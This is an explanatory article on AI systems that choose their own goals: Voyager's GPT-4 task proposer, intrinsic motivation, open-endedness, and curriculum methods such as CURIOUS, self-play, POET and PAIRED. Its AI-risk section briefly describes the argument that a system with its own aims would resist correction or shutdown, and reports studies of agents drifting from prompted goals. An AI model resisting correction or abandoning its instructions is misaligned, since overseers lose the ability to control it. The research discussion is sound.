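# Goals that AI systems set for themselves: automatic curricula, self-proposed tasks and AI-chosen research questions

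## What does it mean for an AI to set its own goal?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work on tasks that people give them, such as translating a page, winning a game or finding a fault in a program. A smaller group generates its own tasks. Some are robots or simulated characters that invent things to practise. Others are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, and these write problems and then train on them. Still others propose research questions and run the experiments. Researchers build such systems partly because a hand-written list of tasks takes expert labour and runs out, and partly because people learn a great deal from problems that nobody set them.

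The video game Minecraft has no fixed end goal or storyline, so players decide for themselves what to do as they roam a large generated landscape, gather materials and craft tools. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of the same name that plays the game without a person choosing its moves, using GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers wrote the aim to "discover as many diverse things as possible" into GPT-4's prompt, the text the model responds to. Software adds a description of the character's surroundings and belongings, along with the tasks it has finished or failed. GPT-4 replies with one short task that no person specified, such as fetching a log of wood if the character owns nothing.

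The researchers' prompt ends with a sample answer in which the inventory is empty and the next task is "Obtain a wood log", so GPT-4 may simply copy its first task from there. The prompt gives no such example for later tasks. A few of those tasks called for a copper sword, which did not exist in the game when the researchers ran the program.

Three things in this example could be called a goal. The standing objective is the broad aim that people give a system to guide the tasks it invents, which here is to discover diverse things. The selection criterion is whatever makes the system pick one candidate task over another. Wang and colleagues wrote part of it as eight rules in the prompt, which require, for instance, that the next task be novel, interesting and not too hard. The unwritten part comes from GPT-4, whose output depends on what its training text led it to associate with a word like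 "interesting". The proposed task is the specific thing to do next, which here is to get one log.

These levels do not always match. One of the eight rules excludes all placing, building, planting and trading, because the program checks success from a text description of the character's status and cannot see the screen. Another rule excludes shelters, even at night. Someone who knew only the standing objective would wrongly expect some building, since it is surely among the diverse things to do in Minecraft. By editing the rules, a developer can change what the agent pursues without changing a word of the stated aim. People who report that an AI "set its own goal" usually mean the proposed task, which leaves open who or what settled the other two levels.

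### Prompts, rewards and policies

Voyager is a language-model agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out what the model writes as actions, and puts the results into the next prompt. GPT-4 writes short pieces of code that move the character, and receives any error messages as text. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input, stay fixed throughout, so anything that changes from one moment to the next has to reach the model through the prompt. Developers usually split a prompt into a system prompt, which holds high-level instructions for the whole conversation, and a user prompt, which holds the details for the next response. Voyager's aim and its eight rules are in the system prompt.

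Reinforcement learning produces agents in another way, and much of the vocabulary for self-chosen goals comes from it. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a reward being a number that follows an action. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the standard formalism. At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ yields the number. The policy is the function that picks the next action from the current state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward

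$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $r_{t+1}$ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a constant above 0 and no greater than 1, can give less weight to rewards that arrive later. In the ordinary case an engineer writes the reward function. The agent gets the numbers for the steps it actually takes and has no access to the function behind them.

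Colas and colleagues start from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal as a mental representation of some future thing that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. In reinforcement learning, this becomes a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as coordinates in a maze, an image, or a phrase about finding a red object, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. A reward function alone is therefore not a goal in this sense. An agent with a goal-conditioned policy takes the description as an input alongside the state, so it can pursue different goals at different times.

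Voyager's goal of getting a log of wood fits this definition loosely. The phrase "Obtain a wood log" is the description. In place of a progress function, a separate call to GPT-4 judges from the character's status whether the task is complete. But Voyager has no numerical reward to maximize, and its weights never change in response to success.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Much of the confusion about self-chosen goals comes from the word "intrinsic", which means different things in reinforcement learning and in arguments about AI risk. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is, roughly, one that the agent itself computes, for example from novelty or surprise, without reference to an outside task. In arguments about risk, an intrinsic goal is one that an agent pursues because of dispositions fixed in its weights, whatever the current prompt contains. Its opposite, an instructed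 goal, is one that the agent pursues because of a current instruction from a prompt, a person or another program.

Reinforcement learning took the term "intrinsic motivation" from psychology. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define it as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for some separate outcome. For example, a student might do homework out of curiosity or to please a parent. The idea first arose in animal experiments, when researchers noticed that many species explore and play without any reinforcement. In people, psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation with a "free choice" test. Participants work on a task, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then tells them that this part is over and leaves them alone with the task and a few distractions. The experimenter takes more time spent back on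 the task as a sign of more intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci report a meta-analysis in which virtually every kind of tangible reward that people expected for performing a task weakened this motivation, and they cite studies in which deadlines, threats and directives did the same.

In *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007), Oudeyer and Kaplan examined psychological theories of intrinsic motivation with robots in mind. They judged the theories too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent, and proposed a typology of rewards that a machine could compute. Their later paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, gives formulas and divides the field into three classes.

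In knowledge-based models, the reward depends on how the agent's predictions compare with what happens. The simplest version is $r = C \cdot E$, where $E$ is the prediction error and $C$ a constant, so the agent seeks out whatever it predicts worst. A more careful version rewards learning progress, meaning the fall in error over time. Comparing errors from different situations can give a false measure of progress. If a robot turns from a leaf blowing in the wind, which it cannot predict, to a white wall, which it can, its error drops sharply even though it has learned nothing. One remedy, which Oudeyer and Kaplan credit to Schmidhuber's work of 1991, is to measure the error on the same situation before and after the predictor updates, and to reward the difference, $r = E - E'$.

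Competence-based models reward control instead of prediction. The agent sets itself a goal, tries to reach it within a time limit, and measures the shortfall between the goal and the result. If the reward grows with the shortfall, the agent chooses the hardest goals it can find. If the reward is the reduction in shortfall since the last attempt, the agent favours goals at which it is currently improving over those it has mastered and those on which it is making no progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan connect this second rule with the psychologist Csikszentmihalyi's idea of "flow", the pleasure of work that is neither too easy nor too difficult. Their remaining class, the morphological models, needs no memory of past predictions or attempts. Such an agent might receive a reward whenever several of its sensors vary together.

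The rough definition of an intrinsic reward as one that the agent computes for itself is misleading in some cases. Oudeyer and Kaplan insist that intrinsic does not mean internal. A child who does homework in the hope of a dream job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework serves something else. For machines, they base the distinction on what the reward depends on. A drive towards surprising situations is intrinsic because it depends only on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. A drive towards food or water is not intrinsic, although it arises inside the body, because it requires certain signals to mean hunger or thirst.

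So an agent can have intrinsic motivation in the reinforcement-learning sense without having an intrinsic goal in the other sense. An engineer chooses the curiosity formula, just as an engineer chooses how a game awards points. Whether a trained policy would keep seeking novelty where nobody wanted it to is a separate question that only an experiment on that policy could settle.

One small experiment suggests what an aim that comes from a model's weights might look like. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent on a simple grid map, with its task specified in the prompt. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent reliably fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers conjecture that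 training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association was sometimes at least as strong as the task in the prompt. An attraction to a useless key falls far short of an aim that holds in every situation, but it has no basis in the instructions and, if the conjecture is right, it comes from training.

### Autotelic agents and open-endedness

Colas and colleagues propose the adjective "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. Such agents are both intrinsically motivated and goal-directed, but an agent can be one without the other. An agent that earns a bonus for surprise is intrinsically motivated, but it has no goals because it doesn't represent a future state to reach. A robot arm that can push a block to any position an engineer names has goals, but the engineer chooses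 them. An autotelic arm would choose the position itself and compute its own reward for getting the block there.

Engineers can often make the ordinary arm autotelic by building the goal generator into it, so the boundary may depend only on which module sets the target. The change does give the agent more to learn, because it must now represent goals and measure its own progress as well as reach them. The distinction between levels still applies, since the designers want a broad repertoire of skills and pick a rule for choosing goals, such as competence progress, while the arm produces the target positions.

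"Open-endedness" is a property of what a system produces, as seen by somebody who watches it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who looks at a system's products, or artifacts, one after another and keeps trying to predict the next ones. Write $\ell(t, T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after studying the first $t$. The system is novel if, however much the observer has studied, less predictable artifacts always lie further ahead:

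$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random noise isn't novel for long, because the observer soon learns that it is noise and has nothing more to find out. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

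Whether a system's output is new and instructive depends on the observer as much as on the system. Hughes and colleagues describe a machine that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, while a student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and instructive. An alien with vast knowledge of the field would not be surprised by them. The observer also determines what counts as interesting, by deciding which features of the artifacts are worth predicting. The paper gives human observers priority because people want artifacts that are valuable to people.

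Open-endedness does not require an agent that chooses its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count biological evolution as open-ended, and also AlphaGo, whose successive strategies kept surprising human experts who had learned from the earlier ones. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go. A steady supply of new tasks does not guarantee that open-endedness will last, either. The agent AdA trains in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, and an algorithm chooses which ones it practises. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA stops producing much novelty after about a month because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network are limited. They also list the Minecraft agent among the open-ended systems already built.

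### Why the source of a goal matters for AI risk

The classic arguments about AI risk start from a system with aims of its own. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either could keep it from achieving those aims, and the danger would grow with its abilities. The usual AI assistant does not obviously fit that description, because its aim comes from a prompt and the next prompt can replace it. With assistants, researchers worry about whether the agent keeps to its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt, exposed them to a competing one, and checked which goal they stated at the end, in the longest runs after more than 140,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Tasks that a system proposes for itself fit neither description well. They arise under an aim that a person wrote, but nobody can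 review them in advance by reading the prompt. If they only fill in the details of that aim, people can control them mainly through the objectives and selection rules they write. If they reflect leanings in the model's weights, a better prompt would not remove the cause, and the classic arguments would apply more to such systems than to ordinary assistants.

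## How did learning agents choose their own goals before language models?

Researchers were building agents that choose their own goals long before GPT-4 picked tasks in Minecraft. In 1993 Kaelbling described a single agent that learns to reach many goals, and in the 2000s roboticists who wanted to model children's learning let such agents pick the goals themselves. Between 2017 and 2021 several groups developed methods for training neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights) to do this in simulated worlds. These networks started with random weights and had never processed any text, so their designers had to write the criterion for choosing goals as a formula. These formulas make it fairly easy to see which parts of a self-chosen goal came from a person.

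### The autotelic loop

In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues reduce many published designs to one loop. The agent starts with an empty memory, an untrained policy, a goal space (the set of goals it may choose from), a reward function that takes the goal as an input, and a sampler, which is the rule for picking the next goal. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes its starting situation, and the sampler picks a goal from the goal space.
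2. The policy takes the goal as an input and acts until the attempt, or episode, ends. The agent stores every step in its memory.
3. The agent draws a batch of old steps from memory and relabels some of them, replacing the goal it had at the time with one that it did in fact reach.
4. It computes its own reward for each of these steps, using the reward function for whichever goal the step now carries.
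5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those rewards. The agent can also use the results to update the sampler and, in more advanced designs, its goal representations and its reward function.

Relabelling helps because an untrained agent almost never succeeds. Suppose the goal is to push a cube to the left edge of a table, but the robot arm knocks it to the right edge. Every step counts as a failure under the original goal, so the agent can learn little from the attempt. If the goal is changed to the right edge, the same movements become a successful example of how to push a cube there. Relabelling requires the agent to have the reward function, so that it can compute the reward for any step under any goal.

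Colas and colleagues identify four things such an agent could learn: how to represent goals, which goals are valid, how to choose among them, and how to measure success. An autotelic agent must at least choose among goals, and in most of the systems they reviewed, engineers define the possible goals and the rewards. In a maze, the possible goals might be all positions inside the walls, and success might mean getting within a fixed distance of the chosen one.

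These agents are hard to evaluate because nobody has set them a task to be scored on. The survey suggests alternatives such as measuring how much of the environment the agent has visited, or testing it on goals that people chose and kept out of its training. Most of the experiments below use goals that people chose, so their results measure how well self-chosen practice prepares an agent for human tasks, not whether the goals it invented were good.

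### Learning progress

The sampler determines which goals the agent practises. One common rule is based on learning progress, measured here as the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule in a reinforcement-learning agent that controls a simulated robot arm facing two cubes.

They divided the arm's goals into four groups, or modules: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point in the air or on the table, and stacking one cube on the other. In about one episode in ten the agent tests itself on a random module and records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Its competence $C_i$ at module $i$ is the average of the last $l$ results, and its learning progress is the difference between that average and the one before it:

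$$LP_i = C_i(n) - C_i(n - l)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests so far on that module. The agent then picks a module with probability

$$p_i = \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N} + (1 - \epsilon) \cdot \frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $N$ is the number of modules and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of choices that the agent makes at random. Within the chosen module it picks a specific goal, such as a target position, uniformly at random.

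In an example with invented numbers, an agent has four kinds of goal and makes 20% of its choices at random ($\epsilon = 0.2$).

| Goal | Older success rate | Recent success rate | Absolute change | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| Push a cube that is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Push a nearby cube | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Lift a cube | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 25% |

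The random choices give each goal 20% ÷ 4 = 5% of the practice. The changes add up to 0.4, so three-quarters of the other 80% goes to pushing the nearby cube (60%) and one-quarter to lifting (20%). The agent spends little time on the goal it has mastered and on the one it cannot reach. Lifting gets a quarter of the total practice because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, which counts a falling success rate the same as a rising one. Without the absolute value, a skill the agent was forgetting would drop back to 5%.

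The rule cannot distinguish an impossible goal from one that is merely too hard for now, because both show a change of zero. The agent can discover that a hard goal has come within reach only through its random choices. In the robot-arm run that Colas and colleagues plotted, the arm learned to reach and push first, and progress on placing and stacking stayed small until about episode 35,000.

To test whether the rule helps an agent recover lost skills, the researchers waited until the arm had learned four modules and then, after about 237,500 episodes, shifted its perception of one cube's position. Performance on the module involving that cube dropped at once. Over ten runs, agents that used learning progress regained 95% of their earlier overall performance in 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose modules at random took 78,000. Both kinds of agent had the same network and relabelling,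 so the comparison isolates the effect of how they chose modules. However, people had defined all the modules, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could discover such categories for itself.

### Why noise defeats novelty

Rewarding an agent for novelty seems simpler than tracking its progress. A common version gives a bonus of $\alpha / \sqrt{N_s}$, where $N_s$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. In an ordinary room this works as intended, because the bonuses shrink with repeated visits and the agent moves on.

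If the room also contains a screen showing random static, each picture differs from all earlier ones. Each is therefore a new state with a count of 1, and the agent earns the full bonus $\alpha$ at every step while it watches. A reward for prediction error fails in the same way, because the agent can never predict the next picture and its error never falls. In both cases the agent keeps earning reward by watching the screen but learns nothing.

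Learning progress avoids this because it rewards change in the agent's performance. The error in predicting static is as large after a thousand pictures as after ten, so learning progress is zero. The same holds for goals the agent can't get better at. Its success rate stays at about 0 if the goal is to make the screen show one particular picture, and at about 0.5 if the goal is for a fair coin to land heads.

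The coin is also a problem for a rival rule that picks goals of intermediate difficulty, because a success rate of 0.5 looks ideal for practice but the agent cannot improve on it. Colas and colleagues explain in the survey that the agent needs to separate failures that practice can fix from failures that come from chance, and that estimates of learning progress are an attempt to do this.

The protection is imperfect because the agent can only estimate its success rates. If it compares two windows of 50 coin tosses each, the difference between the measured success rates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 / 50} = 0.1$, which is as large as the drop for lifting in the example above. Longer windows reduce this false progress but delay the agent's response to real progress.

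In one CURIOUS experiment, the arm had four achievable modules and zero, four or seven impossible ones, which involved pushing randomly moving cubes that were out of reach. With seven impossible modules, an agent that picks at random devotes only 4/11 of its practice, about 36%, to goals it can learn. The advantage of learning progress over random choice grew with the number of impossible modules. The experiment compared learning progress only with random choice, so it does not show how much worse a novelty-seeking agent would have done.

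### Asymmetric self-play: one agent sets tasks for another

Methods that rank goals by learning progress need someone to supply the goals. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) removed this need by having one policy, Alice, demonstrate tasks for another, Bob. The two policies control the same body, one after the other. Alice acts for a while and then outputs a stop signal. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to restore the original state.

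Because Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, a task in the repeat version is possible by construction. The reverse version needs an environment in which actions can be undone. The rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\ t_B - t_A)$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and $\gamma$ here is a scaling constant, not a discount factor. In the maze experiments an episode lasted at most 80 steps and $\gamma$ was 0.1. Suppose Alice takes 10 steps and Bob repeats the task in 12. Alice earns 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 0.2. If Bob fails, the rules charge Bob with all the remaining time, so $t_B$ is 70 and Alice earns 6. If Bob fails at a task that took Alice 35 steps, $t_B$ is 45 and Alice earns only 1. Alice therefore earns most from the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, and as Bob improves, that task gets longer.

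Sukhbaatar and colleagues also prove that if neither policy can improve while the other stays fixed, Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. The proof covers simple cases, where the number of states is finite and an action always has the same effect in a given state. If Bob took too many steps between two states, Alice could earn a positive reward by proposing that pair, so Alice's policy could still improve.

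One experiment used a small grid maze with a light switch, a key switch that opens a door, and a flag. The test task was to turn on the light, open the door and reach the flag. Self-play made up 20% of the training. With the version of self-play in which Bob must repeat the task Alice sets, the agent learned the test task much faster than an agent trained on it directly, and faster than one whose Alice acted at random. In one closely examined run, Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two or three in the same episode.

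How well self-play worked in that experiment depended on how often the light was off at the start of an episode, which neither policy controlled. The light was initially set to be off at the start of half the self-play episodes. When the researchers lowered the proportion to 30%, the repeat version did poorly and the reverse version worked well. With the light usually on at the start, Alice tended to turn it off and Bob had to turn it back on, which is what the test task required. So the agent's self-made tasks were useful only when the researchers' starting conditions made them resemble the test task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also counted only test-task episodes when they reported gains in speed, leaving out the self-play episodes.

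OpenAI's robotics team later removed the test task from training altogether. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated arm to rearrange objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 1 point for setting a valid goal and 5 points if Bob fails, and loses 3 points for leaving objects outside a marked volume. Bob earns points for each object placed correctly and 5 more for completing the arrangement. Each episode contains up to five goals.

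The researchers tested Bob on four tasks with one or two blocks: pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking. Bob learned to do all of them without ever training on them. The comparison agents did train on these tasks, but one with no curriculum made no progress. Another, whose goals gradually moved further from the starting position, learned only to push and flip a single block. Even an agent with all the curricula the team had spent some time making by hand could not learn to pick up or stack. A better designer might still have found a curriculum that works, so the result mainly shows that one is hard to write by hand.

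Whenever Bob failed one of Alice's tasks, the researchers also trained it to imitate the moves Alice had used to reach the goal. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test task. The method therefore worked only because Alice supplied a solution with every goal.

With up to ten objects on the table, the trained arm could also set a table or solve simple puzzles, although it was still unreliable at stacking more than three blocks. Plappert and colleagues describe the method as finding goals "without any human priors". That is true of the individual goals, some of which were unexpected, such as a tower that Alice kept upright with a joint of the arm. But people chose the table, the objects and the marked volume, and decided that Alice would earn points when Bob failed.

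### POET: growing the environment

In self-play the world stays the same and only the tasks within it change. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) at Uber AI Labs let an algorithm change the world as well. Their agents are two-legged walkers, seen from the side, that cross obstacle courses. POET starts with flat ground and keeps a population of courses, each with its own walker. It then repeats three steps.

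POET makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for example by widening the gaps. It alters only courses whose walkers score at least 200, and it keeps a new course only if the walker inherited from the original course scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. POET trains each walker on its own course and also tests it on the others. If a walker scores higher on another course than that course's own walker, a copy of it replaces that walker. Skills learned on one course can therefore help when progress on another has stalled.

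To check whether this detour was necessary, Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had both created and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps. They trained new walkers from scratch five times on each course, for up to 16,000 training steps, with the same optimiser that POET uses. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a course counts as solved at 230. The new walkers walked to a difficult obstacle and stood still until time ran out. They lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still, so small changes to their behaviour only lowered their scores.

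The result shows that easier or different courses can lead to skills that direct training misses. It does not show that POET can solve any course a person might pick, because the three courses came from the set that POET had already solved. Each course consisted of settings for five quantities (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness), and the researchers fixed a maximum for each. POET could combine these settings in ways nobody had planned, but it could not invent a moving obstacle or a reason to walk backwards. Wang and colleagues write that environments, and ultimately the reward function too, would have to change for a process to be truly open-ended.

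### PAIRED: paying for regret

POET needs hand-set limits on how easy or hard an environment can be. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replaced these limits with a reward in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a policy called the adversary learns to set those features.

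The difficulty is choosing what to pay the adversary for. If it places walls at random, the result rarely looks like a maze. If it earns more when the learner does badly, it can simply wall off the exit, and the learner gains nothing from a maze that nobody can solve. Dennis and colleagues therefore train another solver, the antagonist, alongside the learner, which they call the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their returns, a return being the total reward in an episode:

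$$\text{Regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice yields and the best that another choice would have yielded in the same situation. The antagonist's score stands in for that best result. For example, with invented numbers, both solvers might score 0 in a maze without an exit and 0.9 in an easy maze, while in a hard maze the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2. The adversary's reward is the difference between the two scores, which is 0, 0 and 0.6, so it is rewarded only for the maze that is hard but solvable. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the reward disappears and the adversary has to build something harder.

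Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a learner that minimises its worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable environment. The assumptions are that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. That policy's regret is then always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimising worst-case regret rules it out. A learner that maximises its worst-case score has no such guarantee. If a single unsolvable maze is possible, the worst case is failure whatever the learner does, so the worst-case score no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

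In practice the adversary's reward is based on an estimate. Both solvers try each maze several times, and the reward is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. Random outcomes can inflate this reward. Suppose a coin toss decides success or failure in an environment, and each solver tries it four times. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, and the protagonist's average is about 0.5, so the adversary earns about 0.44 on average for a task at which neither solver can improve. The adversary also earns nothing for a maze that is solvable but too hard for both solvers, just as it earns nothing for one without an exit.

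The experiments compared PAIRED with random placement, with an adversary that earns more when the learner does badly, and with a population of such adversaries. The researchers tested the learners in difficult, hand-designed environments not used in training. PAIRED's learners showed more complex behaviour and transferred better to these environments than the others did.

### What people fixed by hand

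All these methods automate the choice of the next task, but they leave different amounts to the designer.

| Method | Environment that people built | Tasks the system could propose | Selection criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | Simulated arm, table and cubes | Targets within a list of modules, each with its own reward function | Change in success rate, plus a fixed share of random choices |
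| Self-play (2017) | Mazes, physics simulations and part of a strategy game | Any state Alice can reach within the step limit | Bob's time minus Alice's |
| Self-play with a robot arm (2021) | Simulated arm, table and random objects | Any arrangement Alice can produce in the marked volume | Bob's failure, with a bonus for valid goals |
| POET | Side-view courses for a walker | Settings of five obstacle features, up to fixed maximums | A score between 50 and 300, with priority for novelty |
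| PAIRED | An environment with some features left open | Any setting of those features | The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's |

The proposed tasks became less predictable, moving from targets in a listed module to arrangements of blocks that nobody had listed. In every row, though, the selection criterion is a formula that the researchers wrote before training, and nothing the agent learned could change it.

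Some researchers regarded this kind of control as desirable. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose autotelic agents that people can teach by influencing how the agents represent or sample goals. They base this on guided play, in which an adult joins a child's game and steers it without taking over.

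One approach was to represent goals in words. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out that a goal given as an image includes everything in the picture. An agent trying to reach a garden might also try to reproduce the colour of the sky, which it cannot control. The phrase "go to the garden" leaves the sky out. Words also combine, so an agent that has learned to pick up an apple can form the goal of picking up a carrot before it has ever done so. But the number of possible phrases is enormous, and many describe things that cannot be done. One remedy Teodorescu and colleagues suggest is to give the agent common-sense knowledge, possibly from a pretrained language model. In 2023, Voyager used a similar idea but had the language model choose the goals as well.

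## How does Voyager decide what to do next?

Voyager uses GPT-4, not a formula, to choose its goals. These choices are unusually easy to examine because everything that influences them, apart from GPT-4's training, is in the prompt as plain text.

### What the prompt contains

The standing objective given to GPT-4 is for the character to discover diverse things, accomplish many diverse tasks and "become the best Minecraft player in the world". The last aim has little to do with diversity. Human players usually work their way up from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones, and GPT-4's training text presumably contains plenty of advice on how to do it.

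The eight rules steer GPT-4 in the same direction. The fifth requires the next task to be "novel and interesting", meaning that the character should "look for rare resources" and "upgrade my equipment and tools using better materials". Another requires the answer to be a single short phrase, such as an order to mine, craft or kill a stated number of something. The eighth bans placing, building, planting and trading, and forbids GPT-4 to begin a task with any of those words. The labels in the status report also include advice. For example, a note beside the character's equipment tells GPT-4 to suggest putting on any better armour the character owns.

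The status report covers the character's belongings, equipment, position, health and hunger, the time of day, the type of landscape, and the blocks and creatures nearby. GPT-4 receives this information in stages. Before the first task, the software sends only the equipment, the position, the nearby blocks and a count of ten basic kinds of item, such as logs, sticks and pickaxes. It adds creatures after 5 completed tasks, the full inventory after 7, the landscape after 10, and health, hunger and time of day after 15. Wang and colleagues designed this schedule so that the agent would begin with basic skills, which let them steer the first goals without writing another rule. For example, GPT-4 cannot propose an early meal on the grounds of hunger, because it does not yet receive the hunger level.

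The prompt lists every failure under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard", although some tasks fail because GPT-4 wrote bad code and others because the game does not allow them.

Once Voyager has completed 15 tasks, the software also gives GPT-4 a set of questions and answers. GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, writes five to ten questions about the current situation and attaches a topic to each, such as "wooden pickaxe". The software uses the topic to find a page in a Minecraft wiki, and GPT-3.5 answers from that page or from its own training. One sample question in GPT-3.5's instructions is about which tasks are suggested after crafting a wooden pickaxe. Some of Voyager's goals may therefore come from human players' advice on the wiki.

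The prompt ends with an instruction for GPT-4 to reason about the agent's progress and then name the task. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.1 for this step and 0 for all the others, so that the proposals would vary a little.

### From a task to a stored skill

When Voyager has a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. The software then searches the skill library, a store of programs that worked on earlier tasks, and retrieves the five whose descriptions best match the suggestion. In a test of 309 searches, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

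GPT-4 then writes a short program that can call the retrieved skills and functions that people wrote in advance to make the character explore, mine, craft, smelt or fight. The software runs the program in the game and collects any messages. In the shovel example, GPT-4 received a message that the character lacked two sticks, and its next version of the program made them first. In another example, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, received an error because no such item existed, and made a wooden axe in the next version.

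GPT-4 then judges the result in a self-verification call and, if the task is incomplete, writes a critique. If the program passes, the software stores it in the library with a description by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 proposes the next task. If it fails, GPT-4 uses the critique to revise the program, for at most four rounds. After the fourth failure, the software puts the task on the failed list and asks GPT-4 for a new one, though GPT-4 may propose the failed task again later.

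Some worked examples in the checker's prompt rely on weak evidence. One accepts rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the character killed a zombie, and another treats any eating task as complete if the hunger bar is full. A character that already carried rotten flesh, or that was never hungry, could pass without doing anything. Wang and colleagues report the opposite error, in which the checker failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. These mistakes also affect later goals, because which list a task goes on depends on the checker's verdict.

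The checker's examples also suggest that the ban on planting was broader than necessary. In one example, planting a wheat seed counts as a success because farmland and wheat appear in the list of nearby blocks, so text alone could confirm at least one kind of task that GPT-4 was not allowed to propose.

### What the 2023 experiments found

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used the March version of GPT-4 to compare Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three earlier methods of running a language model in a loop. None of the three worked in Minecraft as published, so the researchers adapted them. They told them to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Each method had three runs of 160 prompting rounds.

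| Agent | Different items in each run | Average rounds to iron tools | Diamond tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 21 | One run of three, after 102 rounds |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 135 | Never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | Never | Never |
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | Never | Never |

Voyager found an average of 63 items, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the other systems. Three runs is a small sample, but Voyager's worst run found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The speed comparisons are less reliable. The paper counts all three AutoGPT runs as having reached iron tools, yet one of AutoGPT's published item lists contains no tools, so the speed figures may come from different or longer runs. The diamond result is based on a single success.

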